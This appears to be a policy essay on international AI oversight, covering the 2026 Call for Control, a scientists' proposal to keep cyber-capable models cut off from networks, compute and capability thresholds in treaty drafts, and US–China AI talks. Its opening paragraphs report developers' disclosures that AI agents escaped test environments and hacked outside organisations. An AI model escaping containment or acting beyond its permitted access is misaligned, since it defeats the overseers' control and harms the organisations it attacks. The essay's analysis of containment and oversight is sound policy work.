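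The Call for Control is based on evidence that developers published about their own failures. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the main cases. In July 2026 OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the initiative a response to concerns that people at AI companies had expressed. Governments had good reason to believe the developers' admissions because they embarrassed the firms that made them. Firms may make fewer such admissions once an agreement attaches penalties to them.

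The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Call does not specify the thresholds or create the institution (Hindustan Times, 2026). The institution would also need to find out that a model had crossed a threshold, and at present the developer would usually know first. Most frontier developers are in countries that did not sign. The absentees include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

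The scientists' letter matches a proposed rule to a finding most closely. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 experts from 34 countries signed it. Models had escaped through the internet, so the signatories want developers to keep any "cyber-capable" model physically cut off from outside networks by default. A new international body would set standards for safer ways to connect such models, keep a register of escapes, and eventually publish it.

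Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the letter, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The disagreement matters less for containment than for other policies, because a physical barrier would help whether the cause was a model's capabilities or an engineer's mistake. An inspector could also confirm fairly easily that there is no network connection. Deciding which models count as cyber-capable would be harder, and the letter's proposal would need a trusted evaluator to do it.

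### Why drafters count operations

All three research proposals begin with a training-compute threshold. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A developer can, however, estimate the number of operations in advance, because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. An inspector can then compare the estimate with the hardware. Other possible measures are harder to use. Scholefield and colleagues report, for instance, that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data and that training algorithms are hard to quantify.

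Scher and colleagues' draft shows how the check could work. Governments would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, a hidden cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, where it bans training. Inspectors could therefore miss some small clusters without missing a banned training run, as long as nobody linked the clusters together.

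The drafters also tried to stop developers from moving work to later stages of training. Their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10^23 operations. The count leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions, although using more of it can also make a model more capable.

### Where the numbers came from

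The best-known compute thresholds come from domestic and EU rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. When legislators agreed on the figure in December 2023, the European Commission said it covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

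One number was therefore just below the compute used for the biggest models in late 2023, and the other was just above it. Neither was based on a finding that danger begins at that level. Both also depended on rough estimates, since OpenAI had not published the compute it used for GPT-4.

The treaty drafters chose lower numbers for similar reasons. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban at 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24. They thought models below the threshold were unlikely to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They call their numbers guesses. Miotti and Wasil proposed 10^21, which a training run on 16 H100s could pass in less than 18 hours, so their threshold would affect many small laboratories.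 Scholefield and colleagues set no number and would leave the choice to state-run institutes.

Drafters cannot work out the order of magnitude of a compute threshold from the link between compute and capability. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds mostly because they think one that is too high could be catastrophic, while one that is too low would only be expensive.

### How quickly a fixed threshold slips

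*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when governments sign an agreement will take a thirty-sixth of that two years later, or about 2.8 × 10^24, far below a threshold still fixed at 10^26.

The lower limits in the treaty drafts would become outdated just as fast. After two years, a training run just below the threshold of Scher and colleagues' ban could produce a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations at the start, more than three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. After a little over two and a half years, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval under the draft, could produce a model that the original ban was meant to prevent.

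Better training methods would also weaken the inspections, because the hidden cluster that needed two years to produce a banned model would then need about 20 days. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into training methods. The restriction would slow the slippage if it worked, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

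These calculations assume that one average rate applies to every capability and model size, which is unlikely. But even a threefold yearly gain would make a fixed threshold nine times too high after two years.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule like Biden's would not have covered them. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Regulators relying on those estimates might therefore have thought the rule covered models that it did not.

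Outsiders cannot confirm Kaplan's figures. The figures support his argument against simple limits on AI, but they also give regulators a reason to lower compute thresholds, which would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the number of chips a company owns may still indicate how fast it can make progress, even if the size of a single training run becomes a poor guide to danger.

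### Who could change the number

Regular revision would limit the error. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At a sixfold annual rate, the threshold could be six times too high by the next meeting. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The error would then grow to only about 35 per cent between revisions, but governments rarely renegotiate anything that often, so they would have to delegate the decision.

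Scher and colleagues would delegate only part of the power to set thresholds. Their technical body would propose new thresholds, and its director-general could change one immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a two-thirds majority can tighten limits over a country's objection. The two governments would also appoint the director-general and could dismiss them, so the experts would be independent of either government alone, but not of the two together.

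A government that could not get the ban's threshold lowered could still stop a training run that worried it. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any training above 10^22 operations in writing before it began, and either could refuse. In practice, the limit might therefore be whatever the more cautious inspector would accept. Each government could also abuse this power to block the other's companies, and the agreement might not survive many refusals that looked commercially motivated.

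Scholefield and colleagues give state-run institutes more authority. The institutes would set the threshold, test models above it and decide whether a risk was unacceptable. If it was, governments would have to ensure that developers paused. But tests that examine a model's inner workings may require security clearance, so an institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results, even though an American or Chinese institute, for example, would have a national interest in favourable results for its own country's companies.

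### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold would continue to cover the same abilities as training became more efficient. If a duty began when a model could break into a defended computer network without help, a developer that trained such a model with a hundredth of the compute would still have the duty. The threshold would also cover abilities gained through reinforcement learning or extra compute during use.

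The disadvantage is that somebody competent and trusted has to test the model. Two inspectors who count the same chips should get nearly the same answer, but evaluators' results depend on how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities.

Testing a finished model may also come too late, because someone could already have stolen it or it could have escaped. Two of the proposals reduce this problem by testing during training. Scholefield and colleagues would have institutes evaluate a model at intervals, and the technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could demand copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

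Both proposals therefore use both kinds of threshold. Compute determines which training runs receive attention, and testers then look for danger. This seems better than relying on either alone, because a low compute threshold does less harm if its main effect is to trigger a test. But lowering the threshold would give testers more work. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24, to offset two years of progress, could add dozens of models to be tested, and few organisations can test even one of them thoroughly. If governments left the threshold unchanged to limit the testers' workload, the most efficient developers would escape testing.

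### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Scher et al. and Scholefield et al. both say that an agreement would need the United States and China. Neither government has said that their recent talks rest on a shared technical finding. Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of both decisions, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a very similar account from the Chinese side.

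The news site Arab48 noted that the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would qualify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, but an official would still have to decide whether to call Beijing about, say, an agent that escaped for an hour and did no damage. A channel can be useful without a precise definition, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was, but a limit on frontier models would need one because the parties would have to know when they had broken the limit.

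Bessent came closest to describing an official channel for experts in November, when he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have named the people who would do this or published any results. Trump had already suggested in September that the exchange would have limits, saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

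When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the more general Chinese account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approved hundreds of AI-selected targets an hour would be involved in each decision, but might not have time to judge any of the targets. Experts could study how much time a person needs to notice a bad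 recommendation, and negotiators could use the answer to define "involved".

Some unofficial contacts exist. In October, experts discussed the dialogue at the Brookings Institution in Washington, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a UN-centred system. Its listed contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent but no American frontier developer, and it criticises export controls and "technological blockades", so American officials could easily dismiss it as the Chinese position. The UN's scientific panel has American and Chinese members, but it is not allowed to study military AI.

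American and Chinese negotiators do not yet have a common estimate of even a simple quantity, such as how much compute it takes to train a model that can hack a defended network. In 1958, when the Soviet Union and the United States were hardly on better terms than the United States and China are now, their scientists produced a joint report on detecting nuclear tests. New data soon undermined the report, but it had given both governments a specific claim, with numbers that their experts could dispute.
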